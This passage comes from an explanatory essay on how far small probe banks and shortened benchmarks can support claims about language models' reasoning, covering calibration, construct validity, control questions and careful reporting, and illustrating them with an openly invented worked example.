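| Average of random questions | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with a fitted prediction | 50 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions, with a bias correction | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of random questions | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The method that did best on similar models had nearly three times the error of a plain average on stronger ones. The item response method was no longer better than the plain average, but it was not much worse. Polo and colleagues had found that their method still worked well on the newest models in their data, but the gap between those models and the older ones was much smaller than in this experiment.

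For stronger models, asking 100 random questions beat every method that used 50. Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the number of random questions also works better for similar models, but in their own averages the best method with 50 questions did better, with an error of 2.7 points compared with 3.3 for 100 random questions. Good calibration can therefore replace some questions when the new models resemble the old ones, but a tester comparing the latest models usually can't assume that they do.

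Later results are similar. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports an attempt to predict models' missing benchmark scores from their existing ones. For the median model among 84, the typical error was 7.6% of the score, or about four points on a score of 50. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but not to separate close competitors. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on shortened tests and found no degree of shortening that is safe for every benchmark. A shortened test can preserve the overall ranking but still reverse the order of models with close scores. Comparing those models may require almost the whole test, and Ling and colleagues advise leaving a comparison unresolved if the shortened test can't settle it.

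### What a bank of failures lacks

The designer of a calibrated test with a dozen questions knows far more about each question than someone who writes a dozen traps by hand. Nobody has estimated the difficulty or discrimination of Li's tasks, and v2 doesn't contain enough data to do it. Fitting the two-parameter model would mean estimating 24 values for the tasks and three for the models from 36 error rates, one for each combination of task and model, each based on only a few responses.

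A trap may also be poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. A question chosen because a strong model failed it may reflect a quirk of that model, and weaker models may get it right. In the earlier results on hidden requirements, such as the need to take the car to the car wash, four models took both SaliTrap and CORE-100. SaliTrap kept questions that models failed, while CORE-100 chose its questions before testing any model. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on both, but the order of the other three was reversed. Question selection may have contributed, but the tests also had different answer formats, and the CORE-100 scores were close together.

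*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that takes nearly the opposite approach from a probe bank. It has 15 kinds of task, from basic exercises to problems that no current model solves. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided adversarial tricks and the quirks of particular models, and used a two-parameter item response model to study how well the tasks separate 24 models. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, although all three scored within four points of one another on a popular mathematics test. Calibrating on only 24 models may make the estimates for individual tasks rough, but gaps this large don't depend on precise calibration.

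Someone could calibrate Li's bank by running it on a hundred or more models. They would have to treat each task as the unit, rather than each of the 324 prompts, because the standard item response model assumes that answers are independent once ability is taken into account. Answers to different wordings of one task are still correlated, which is also why they reduce the effective sample size. The calibrated bank might then rank very different models by how well they avoid these 12 traps. It still couldn't rank them by reasoning ability, because the 12 traps aren't a sample of reasoning problems in general, however well *a* and *b* are estimated.

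## Whether a small test can certify or refute reasoning ability

Even if a tester ran Li's 12 tasks thousands of times in every wording and knew a model's score exactly, that score would be a poor measure of reasoning ability if something else had produced it. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures, is therefore separate from precision. Testers can examine it by asking what else could produce the same pattern of answers.

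Take the question about Lena's pens again. A model that says three packs of six are not enough for 20 pens has given the right answer. It may have multiplied three by six and compared the result with 20, but other behaviours would give the same answer:

| Behaviour | Needs 20, buys 3 packs | Needs 21, buys 3 packs | Needs 20, buys 4 packs | Needs 28, buys 4 packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies and compares | no | no | yes | no |
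| Always says no | no | no | no | no |
| Says no unless the number needed is a multiple of six | no | no | no | no |
| Says no to three packs and yes to four | no | no | yes | yes |

More questions about three packs and 19 to 23 pens wouldn't help, because all four behaviours produce "no" every time. The two questions about four packs are enough to separate the correct method from the other three. A wrong answer of "yes" to the original question also has several possible causes.

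### How benchmarks justify their names

Many benchmark designers never argue that their questions measure the ability they name. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, cut these to 522 with a keyword search and an automatic screen, and had 29 experts read those.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

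These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its standard for evidence was loose, since a paper could qualify by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to show what a good justification involves. Its creators present it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but a wrong answer could also come from misunderstanding the text or making an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each skill contributes. They also suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 3 × 6, which the scoring program evaluates, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count as reasoning errors.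 They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but that anyone who extends the result to logical reasoning should give a clearer explanation.

### When observations identify a property

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turn the question about rival explanations into a theorem. They start with a list of possible behaviours, the observations that a tester will collect, and a property that each behaviour either has or lacks. Let τ(*h*) be 1 if behaviour *h* has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and write *h* ≡ *h*′ if the two behaviours look the same on every observation collected. The observations identify the property if and only if, for every pair of behaviours on the list,

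τ(*h*) ≠ τ(*h*′) implies *h* ≢ *h*′

A test can determine whether a behaviour has a property exactly when any two behaviours that differ in the property produce different observations. If two behaviours produce the same observations but only one has the property, any rule based on the observations must give the same verdict on both, so it gets one of them wrong. If there is no such pair, the behaviours that fit a given set of observations either all have the property or all lack it, so the tester can find the answer by checking any one of them.

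Sample size doesn't appear anywhere in the theorem, so even ten thousand more questions can't separate two behaviours that answer all of them identically.

Luo and colleagues apply this to small logic problems whose answers can be true, false or unknown. Each problem comes in an original version, a version with an edit that changes the correct answer, and a version with an edit that doesn't. The tester can assign the letters A, B and C to the answers in six ways, and can either read the letter the model writes or compare the probabilities the model gives to the three letters. This makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 possible observations for each problem.

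The researchers then defined seven simple behaviours. The ideal one gives the correct answer every time. Another keeps its original answer whatever the edit, and a third changes its answer after any edit at all. The other four depend on particular letters or on how the tester reads the answer. The table shows what happens as the tester adds observations:

| Observations | Number | Groups the tester can tell apart | Behaviours that look ideal but aren't |
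|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Add the edit that changes the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Add the edit that doesn't | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Add the other way of reading the answer | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Add the other five letterings | 36 | 7 | 0 |

All seven behaviours look the same on the original question alone, but a tester with all 36 observations can tell them apart. Two well-chosen observations are enough to identify the ideal behaviour, and an exhaustive search found 26 suitable pairs. In each pair, one observation is a written answer to the version whose correct answer has changed, using a lettering other than the first. The other is a probability comparison on the version whose correct answer hasn't changed. Each pair therefore includes all four kinds of variation in the table, though not every combination of them.

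The result holds only for the seven behaviours on the list. A model that had memorised the answers to those two observations would also look ideal. A model could answer every question on any given finite test correctly and every other question wrongly. Drawing the questions at random and keeping them secret makes this very unlikely, but a tester still has to assume something about how models behave. A test can therefore certify an ability only against the alternatives that someone has thought of or made improbable.

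### What happened with real models

Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024, on 48 sets of these problems. The models answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly (95% interval 60.0% to 64.2%) but responded correctly to changes only 32.4% of the time (30.4% to 34.5%). These intervals are far apart, so accuracy on the original questions is a bad substitute for measuring how well the models respond to changes.

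The gap is weaker evidence against reasoning ability than it looks. To count as responding correctly, a model must answer both the original and the changed question correctly, and keep its answer when an edit doesn't change the correct answer. A model with an independent 62% chance of answering each version correctly would meet all three conditions only 24% of the time, even if the changes gave it no special trouble.

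The researchers' earlier pilot is more revealing. In the 232 cases where a model got the original question right, it kept its answer after a harmless edit 91.8% of the time, but when an edit changed the correct answer, it switched to the new one only 16.8% of the time. These figures suggest a tendency to stick with the original answer, but a reluctance to say "unknown" would produce them too, because "unknown" was always the new correct answer in the pilot. The later problems address that explanation by changing the answers in all six possible directions. The form of the edits could also explain the results, since those that changed the answer replaced a statement, while the harmless ones added one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

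In the pilot, neither model met the full standard of 36 correct observations on any of the 24 sets of problems, so both scored 0%. Formatting was part of the reason. When Llama had to write a letter within eight tokens, it failed to give valid answers to both the original and edited versions in 140 of 144 cases. Reporting the 0% without this detail would make Llama's reasoning look worse than the evidence justifies.

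### Saying what reasoning is

A tester needs some account of what reasoning is to list the alternatives to it. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should work this out before they write a benchmark. A nomological network is a set of expected relations between an ability, the tasks that make it up, and other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955.

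Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks such as continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. In the example, people's reasoning ability should rise with their working memory but be unrelated to their emotional intelligence. A researcher would build a benchmark for each task, checking that its questions represent the task and that its results agree with those of independent benchmarks of the same task. They would then combine the scores into a measure of reasoning and test many models. If the measure is valid, models' reasoning scores should also rise with their working memory scores (convergent validity) but not with their emotional intelligence scores (discriminant validity). A bank of a dozen trick questions could supply at most part of the benchmark for one of these tasks.

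This approach has two main rivals. The causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues set out in 2004, requires that the ability exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Under the inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers check whether the evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives them too little help in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means, although Kane also accepts that abstract abilities typically need a network.

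For most probe banks, the inferential account seems more useful. Someone who claims only that a model fails certain ticket-counting problems needs good evidence about those problems but doesn't need a theory of reasoning. They need the network when they say the model can or can't reason, because readers will take that as a prediction about many other tasks.

The network's predictions may also fail. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests are bad or the theory doesn't fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, which is reasonable for a new benchmark, but some evidence already suggests that the theory doesn't transfer to language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to fit abilities from the same theory to the results of 591 models.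 The researchers couldn't get an acceptable fit and ended up with one general factor that affected every test and another that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

### Measuring validity across thousands of models

Kearns tried to measure construct validity directly, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, so models that did well on one task usually did well on others. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in lists.

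Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which explains part of this pattern. After Kearns removed the estimated effect of size, the average correlation was still 0.48. A correlation between a new probe bank and an established reasoning test is therefore weak evidence that the bank measures reasoning, because the bank would probably correlate with many other tests too.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" represents each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus error specific to that task. It lets the abilities depend on a language model's size and assumes scores follow an S-shaped curve. A conventional version, with straight lines and no size term, produced one dominant factor accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

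Most of the improvement seems to come from the S-shaped curve, although Kearns attributes it to separating size from ability. In the thesis's own results, a version with the curve but no size term gave almost the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%.

Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Even with 19 tasks and thousands of models, then, it is hard to isolate an ability clearly distinct from doing well on tests in general.

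### A positive conclusion from invented languages

People who think highly of language models can also read too much into small tests. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to refute the strong form of a popular criticism, that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything these models write. The researchers described the rules of invented languages, without examples, to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode. They used seven tasks and collected 50 outputs per task from each.

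One comparison gives models the same list of letter pairs that are rare in English in two different prompts. The first prompt asks for an ordinary English story. The second presents the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. If models merely repeated the prompt's contents, both prompts should produce similar numbers of rare pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2% with the first prompt and 56.6% with the second. OLMo and Qwen with thinking showed similar jumps. For Llama, the medians were 0% and 0.04%, a difference that could easily be chance.

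This is a good design because it separates two explanations that usually predict the same output, but the prompts also differ in other ways, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge.

In the hardest task, models had to translate sentences into a code of numbers and punctuation under about 17 rules, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had medians of 0. Qwen with thinking also produced some exact translations, which are the study's best evidence of reasoning because a model that only followed familiar word patterns would have almost no chance of getting a whole string right. Many of the other translations beat random strings of characters, but a model could do that by using some of the right symbols in roughly the right order.

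Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They use a success to refute a general claim, much as Ullman's argument from counterexamples uses failures. If surface patterns can't explain an exact translation, they can't explain everything that Qwen writes. The study's title and conclusions extend the claim to language models in general, including base models, which are trained only to predict text. Llama, the only base model tested, did better than random strings on an easier translation task, but its results on the story comparison and the hardest translation give little support for the broader claim.

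It is also unclear what the study rules out. Zimmerman and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between surface patterns and meaning, and they don't list the surface strategies a model might use. Without such a list, nobody can apply Luo and colleagues' theorem to check whether the tasks separate surface patterns from meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for phrases from their tasks and found no relevant matches, so direct copying is unlikely. Qwen might still have learned a general procedure from similar puzzles. Some people would call that abstraction and others sophisticated pattern matching, and the translations can't show which description is right.

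One of the supporting arguments is weaker still. The researchers take models' worse performance on tasks they considered more complex as a sign that meaning guides the output. But they also report that the order of difficulty roughly matched how many fragments the answers required in a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The number of fragments is a surface property, and an account based on familiar patterns would also predict that models struggle to write unfamiliar strings.

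Zimmerman and colleagues explicitly don't claim to have shown reasoning, but they do draw a broad negative conclusion about other tests. Models that do poorly on their test score well on benchmarks such as GSM8K, and the researchers think the most plausible explanation is that at least some of those benchmarks lack construct validity. Yet a model could fail a 17-rule translation into punctuation because it lost track of one rule, or because it understood the rules but couldn't produce the symbols. The researchers say the outputs can't distinguish a rule the model never represented from one it couldn't carry out. GSM8K could therefore be a good test of grade-school math even if every model that passes it fails this translation.

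### Simple failures beside the mathematics of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly closer to the best than a standard method guarantees, which means that no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the problem for years. Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable without AI help but recognised that it used an entirely new mathematical code, invented for the purpose. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026), in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4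 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

One proof of this kind is far better evidence of ability than one correct answer about pens. A model that guesses will get a yes/no question right half the time, and it may have seen a popular puzzle in training. It can't produce a long, computer-checked proof by guessing, and the construction Moshkovitz describes can't have been copied from earlier work on the problem. Very few other explanations fit the result, so these proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI models can't do multi-step deductive reasoning at all.

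The proofs don't show how often the models succeed. Working out a success or failure rate also requires the number of problems tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, of which it counted 63% as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems. That rate is impressive for questions that had defeated mathematicians, but a reader who saw only the successes couldn't tell it from 60%. OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems earlier in the year, and Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's Noam Brown as saying that it had tried others without success.

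Models released in the same year also made some very simple mistakes. GPT-5.4, for example, failed more than half of the car wash questions in CORE-100. It wasn't one of the models that produced the proofs, but even if it had been, its performance on one task would not be a good basis for predicting its performance on the other. A mathematical problem states its conditions precisely, and Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The car wash question depends on an unstated condition, and people usually want a quick reply.

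Kearns's correlations show that test results have some predictive value when we compare models. But the correlations came from multiple-choice tasks given to open models, and some pairs of tasks were barely related. We also can't tell from a tendency across thousands of models which questions a particular model will get wrong.

"This model can reason" becomes a testable claim once it specifies a set of problems *D*, the conditions *c* under which the model works, and a level of reliability *r*. If *p*(*x*, *c*) is again the probability of a correct answer to question *x* under conditions *c*, the claim is that

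average of *p*(*x*, *c*) over *D* ≥ *r*

The average was about 0.06 for OpenAI's 4,000 problems under the conditions OpenAI used. A small test can refute the claim that a model is always right or always wrong on *D*, but even a perfect score on a dozen problems is too little evidence to certify a high value of *r*. Unless *D* is stated, neither result can confirm or refute anything definite.

How high *r* needs to be depends on whether wrong answers can be caught. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had been withdrawn. A mathematician with such a checker can benefit from a model that fails 94% of the time, because the checker rejects the failures. Someone asking whether to walk or drive has no such checker and will want a model that is almost never wrong.

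## How to build and report a probe bank

Testers can prevent most of this over-reading by making a few decisions before the model answers anything. The example in this section, including its results, is invented. A small team suspects that Model M rounds to the nearest whole number when it should round up, as in the question about Lena's pens. They plan a bank of 18 tasks to test this. They have also written a program that searches for wordings likely to cause errors, and they want to know whether it works better than choosing wordings at random.

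### Before the model answers anything

The team first writes down the claim they want to test: "With default settings, Model M fails some problems that ask how many containers of a fixed size someone needs, where rounding to the nearest whole number gives too few." Below it, they state that they won't rank Model M, estimate how often its users meet the error, or judge its reasoning in general. This makes it harder to overstate the results later. For example, *Reasoning Benchmark*, an undated page for a hobby project with 144 short trick questions, states that the set is "not a universal model ranking" and that automatic scoring covers only the final answer.

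Official guidance supports this step but covers only part of the process. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, partly because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims" they can make. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before preparing the model for testing. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this guidance was the Network's first best-practice document. The document doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST announced a draft that does cover analysis and reporting. Comments on the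 draft closed in March, and the Network's guide still linked to it in July.

Next, the team needs 18 tasks that they haven't picked for being tricky, so they write a rule to generate the numbers. A computer draws a container size *s* from 5 to 12, a number of full containers *k* from 2 to 9, and a remainder *r* that is at least 1 but less than half of *s*. (For Lena's 20 pens, *s* is 6, *k* is 3 and *r* is 2.) One member of the team then writes a short story around each set of numbers, in which someone needs *ks* + *r* items. The right answer is *k* + 1 containers, but rounding to the nearest whole number gives *k*.

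The random draw lets the team use the results to infer something about other problems that the same rule and author would produce. The team also doesn't have to rely on its own sense of what will be hard for a model, which may be poor. When NIST analysed 22 models' answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

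A second person then works out every answer without seeing the key. One task asks how many eight-seat minibuses 50 people need. The answer in the key is 7, since 50 divided by 8 is 6.25, but the second person gets 8 because they reserved one seat in each minibus for a driver. The team changes the wording to "eight passenger seats". Without this check, they might have marked a sensible answer from Model M as wrong. The same check would have caught the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution.

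Agreement between language models would be a bad way to screen trap questions. If two models choose the same wrong answer, the check will either discard a good question or confirm a wrong key. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, used this kind of check, keeping a machine-written question only if at least two of three models chose the same answer. The method takes little work and suits a set of 5,000 ordinary questions.

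The team also asks people the same questions in the same format, so that it doesn't call the problems trivial without checking. If people get 190 of 216 answers right, or 88%, the team can't treat every wrong answer from the model as a sign that it lacks some basic ability, because people with that ability missed 12%. In Wang's pilot, 20 people scored at or near the maximum on the basic questions, which is better support for calling a question easy.

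### Control questions

Each task gets two companions that differ from it by one number. For Lena, one companion changes the 20 pens to 22 and the other changes them to 18. These are the answers that four different methods would give:

| Method | 20 pens | 22 pens | 18 pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round up if there is a remainder (correct) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Round to the nearest whole number | 3 | 4 | 3 |
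| Always round down | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Round down, then always add one | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No two rows are the same, so the three questions together can separate all four methods, which the first column alone couldn't do.

This idea became popular in language research in 2020 with the CheckList method of Ribeiro and colleagues, which has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case that checks one ability. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding a sentence about pencils. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, such as reducing the number of pens. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

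In the same year, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues published *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They had experts make small edits to test questions from ten datasets, usually changing the right answer. Models did much worse on the edited questions, by up to 25% in some cases. The experts hadn't set out to write adversarial questions, so the drop is better evidence of a real weakness than a similar drop on questions kept because a model failed them.

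The scoring program also needs controls. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends control submissions for tests of AI agents, along with pilots that use human judges. For a probe bank, the team can write a few dozen responses whose correct verdicts they already know, including "Four packs", "4 packs, which makes 24 pens" and "Not 4, just 3". Running these through the answer extractor can reveal faults early, with almost no effort.

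Then the team freezes the tasks, the wordings, the extractor and the list of acceptable answers, and publishes a hash of the file so others can confirm that nothing has changed. After that, the team can't drop a task because Model M gets it right, or widen the list of acceptable answers for one model and not another.

Researchers still need practice tasks before the real run. The Network's guide suggests setting aside a few items for exploration, then using 70% to 80% of the rest to adjust prompts and settings and 20% to 30% for the final result. With 18 tasks, that would leave about four or five for the final result. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and for a bank this small it is better to write six extra tasks for debugging and keep all 18 for the real run.

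### During the run

The bank has 20 wordings per task, which makes 360 prompts. The team fixes the budget at 540 queries and divides it equally:

- Uniform sampling gets 180 queries, with ten different wordings chosen at random for each task.
- The search program also gets ten queries per task, but it chooses the wordings and can repeat them. It has its own random seed.
- The 36 control questions get five random wordings each.

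With a fixed budget, the team can't keep searching until the list of failures looks impressive. Uniform sampling is the matched baseline for the search program.

Careful researchers save every raw response, along with the exact model version, date, settings and provider. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. Models can also become unavailable during a study. While Wang was collecting data for MIRROR, a provider withdrew one model, and every call to another failed. If researchers report only "Model M", readers may apply the result to versions that nobody tested.

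### Reading the responses

These are the invented results after review:

| | Uniform sampling | Search program | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Mismatches | 31 | 36 | 5 |
| Confirmed errors | 24 | 29 | 3 |
| Prompt keys with a confirmed error | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Tasks with a confirmed error | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Two reviewers independently read all 72 mismatches, shuffled together with a random 50 of the 149 matches from uniform sampling. They can't see the automatic verdict or which method chose the prompt. If they knew a program had flagged a response, they might look harder for a mistake in it.

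Wang hid the automated scores during a similar audit of 420 items from six of MIRROR's experiments. The human and automatic labels agreed on 89.8% of them. Wang attributes 40 of the disagreements to errors in reading the models' responses, one to an ambiguous item, and one to a genuine labelling error. That makes 42, but the agreement rates for the separate experiments imply 43, so one disagreement is unexplained. A published list of all the disputed items would let readers find it.

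Wang emphasises that only one item in 420 (0.24%) had a genuine labelling error, but misread responses also produce wrong scores. In the experiment on whether models notice false premises, 35 of 220 items (16%) had this fault. Wang concludes that the extreme differences between models in that experiment are real, but the audit establishes this only if the misreadings affected all the models about equally.

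Five people then labelled another 600 items without seeing the scores. All five agreed on 85.5% of the items, and any two of them agreed on 89.7% to 96.3%. At those rates, two reviewers would disagree on about three to seven of the invented team's 72 mismatches. Suppose they disagree on six, and a third reviewer counts four of those as model errors. The confirmed total is 56, but the third reviewer's decisions could have put it anywhere from 52 to 58, and a report should give that range. Blinding also can't remove every bias. MIRROR used its own authors as auditors, and people who want a benchmark to succeed may overlook the same problems.

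### When there is too much to read

If two people each spend three minutes on a response, reading the 122 responses in the invented review takes about 12 person-hours, and reading all 540 would take 54. On a larger test, someone has to choose which responses to read.

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies a closely related problem, how to choose which answers people should review before a system releases the rest. One method prompts the model to judge whether each answer is right and uses the probability it assigns to "yes". The other trains a classifier on the model's internal activity during that judgement. When people could review only 5% of the answers, the classifier caught more errors in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

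The size of the budget matters when comparing such methods. On one set of maths problems, the researchers couldn't establish a difference between the two methods over the whole ranking, but at 5% review the classifier caught 9.3 points more of the errors. They also give a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = π(1 − R)/(1 − b)

Here π is the error rate before review, b is the share of answers reviewed, and R is the share of errors caught. Suppose a test has 3,000 matches and 3% of them contain a hidden error. Reviewers who read a random 150 would find four or five of the 90 errors. If a ranking put 30% of the errors in the first 150, the reviewers would find 27, and the error rate among the remaining matches would fall to 2.2%.

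The invented team can't use the classifier because it needs many answers that people have already graded. It also performed worse whenever Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and used it on another. But their results suggest that a tester who has thousands of responses and wants to find errors should read the suspicious ones first.

The same order would distort an estimate of the number of errors. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be, using simulated bank transfers. Its small test set keeps all 1,251 money-laundering transfers from a full set of about a million transfers, but only two legitimate transfers for each of them. A detector that flags everything is right 33.3% of the time on the small set and 0.123% of the time on the full one. The second figure can be recovered from the small set because each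 transfer's chance of selection is known and the transfer can be weighted accordingly. Reviewers who read suspicious responses at a higher rate than others also need to record each response's chance of selection.

### Counting and publishing

The search program produced 29 confirmed errors and uniform sampling produced 24, but uniform sampling found errors on more distinct prompts, counted by prompt key. The program's errors came from only 17 prompts because it kept returning to wordings that had already produced errors.

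The average error rate of 13% under uniform sampling hides large differences between tasks. All 24 errors came from six tasks, which had 9, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1 errors in ten queries each. The first two tasks produced errors in most wordings, while the single errors in the last two may have more to do with how a particular query was phrased. In a real example from NIST, models averaged about 83% both on reading tables and on spotting invalid arguments. They were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another.

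The team also publishes the 16 mismatches that the reviewers rejected. In nine, the extractor picked the wrong number. Four had formatting problems, and in three, an extra sentence had changed the question. Readers need these cases as well as the confirmed errors to check whether the reviewers were too strict or too lenient.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, are unusually open about such details. They examined eight attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer three research questions. All eight were wrong, and each relied on an important claim that the model hadn't justified. The paper reports that a ninth attempt hit a usage limit, that an earlier batch of proofs was cut short, and that the automatic judge crashed on one sentence. It also states that one person audited the proofs by hand, with no second reader, and that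 eight proofs are "too few to make population-level claims".

Simple arithmetic supports that caution. If the eight proofs were independent, eight out of eight would be compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. But they came from only three questions, and with three independent cases the figure drops to 37%. The paper also reports 100% precision for its automatic check for unjustified claims, but the check flagged only five proofs, and five correct flags out of five are compatible with a true precision as low as 55%. The check also missed half of the faulty proofs. The paper's title still refers to "Large Language Models", although the new experiment covered only one model.

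### The same results, reported twice

Here is an over-read version of the invented results:

> Model M failed 72 times on RoundTrap, a new benchmark of quantitative reasoning. Any child can solve these problems, and the failures show that the model is fundamentally unable to reason about quantities. A new adversarial search found 16% more failures than random prompting.

The 72 and the 16% both come from the results table. But 72 is the number of mismatches, 16 of which weren't the model's errors, and the 16% comes from comparing 36 mismatches with 31 without accounting for the repeated prompts. The team tested no children, and 12% of people's answers were wrong. Model M had no confirmed errors on 12 of the 18 tasks under uniform sampling, so "inability" is the wrong word.

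A version that keeps to the evidence is longer and less exciting:

> Model M (version 2.1, default settings, 9 to 11 November 2026) gave 24 confirmed wrong answers in 180 queries about 18 container problems. A published rule generated the numbers, and a random draw chose the wordings. The errors came from 24 prompts and six problems. The share of new problems from the same rule and author that would produce at least one error in ten queries is probably between 16% and 56%. In 22 of the 24 errors, the model gave the nearest whole number. On control questions, where rounding to the nearest number gives the right answer, it made only 3 errors in 180 queries, which supports rounding to the nearest number as the suspected cause. The search program produced 29 confirmed errors from 17 prompts and showed no clear advantage over random choice. Reviewers rejected 16 of 72 mismatches, all of which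 appear in the appendix. They also found one wrong answer when they checked a random 50 of the 149 matches, so the 180 responses probably contain a few more errors than the 24 confirmed. People answered 88% of the same problems correctly. These results do not rank Model M or measure its general reasoning ability.

The interval from 16% to 56% is wide because it depends on only 18 tasks.

### What each claim needs

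| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The answer didn't match the key | The log of the run |
| The model got this prompt wrong | A reviewer's check of the question, the key and the full response |
| It usually gets this prompt wrong | Repeated runs, with the number of successes as well as errors |
| It gets this task wrong in different wordings | Several wordings chosen in advance, with results for all of them |
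| It fails for a particular reason | Control questions on which the rival explanations predict different answers |
| It gets a certain share of the bank wrong | Every prompt or a random sample, a check of some matches, and an interval |
| It is weak at this kind of task | A written definition of the kind, tasks drawn from it without regard to the model's past errors, and an interval based on the number of tasks |
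| A search method finds more errors | A matched baseline, and confirmed errors counted by prompt key |
| It does worse than another model | The same tasks and conditions for both, and a gap too large to blame on the choice of tasks |
| People find these questions easy | Answers from people who saw the same questions in the same format |
| It can't do the task | Failure under the best instructions anyone has found, which still leaves open that better ones exist |
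| Users often meet this error | A sample of real questions, asked with the settings people really use |
| It can, or can't, reason | A theory of reasoning and a range of tests that cover it, which no single small bank can supply |

### Costs and disagreements

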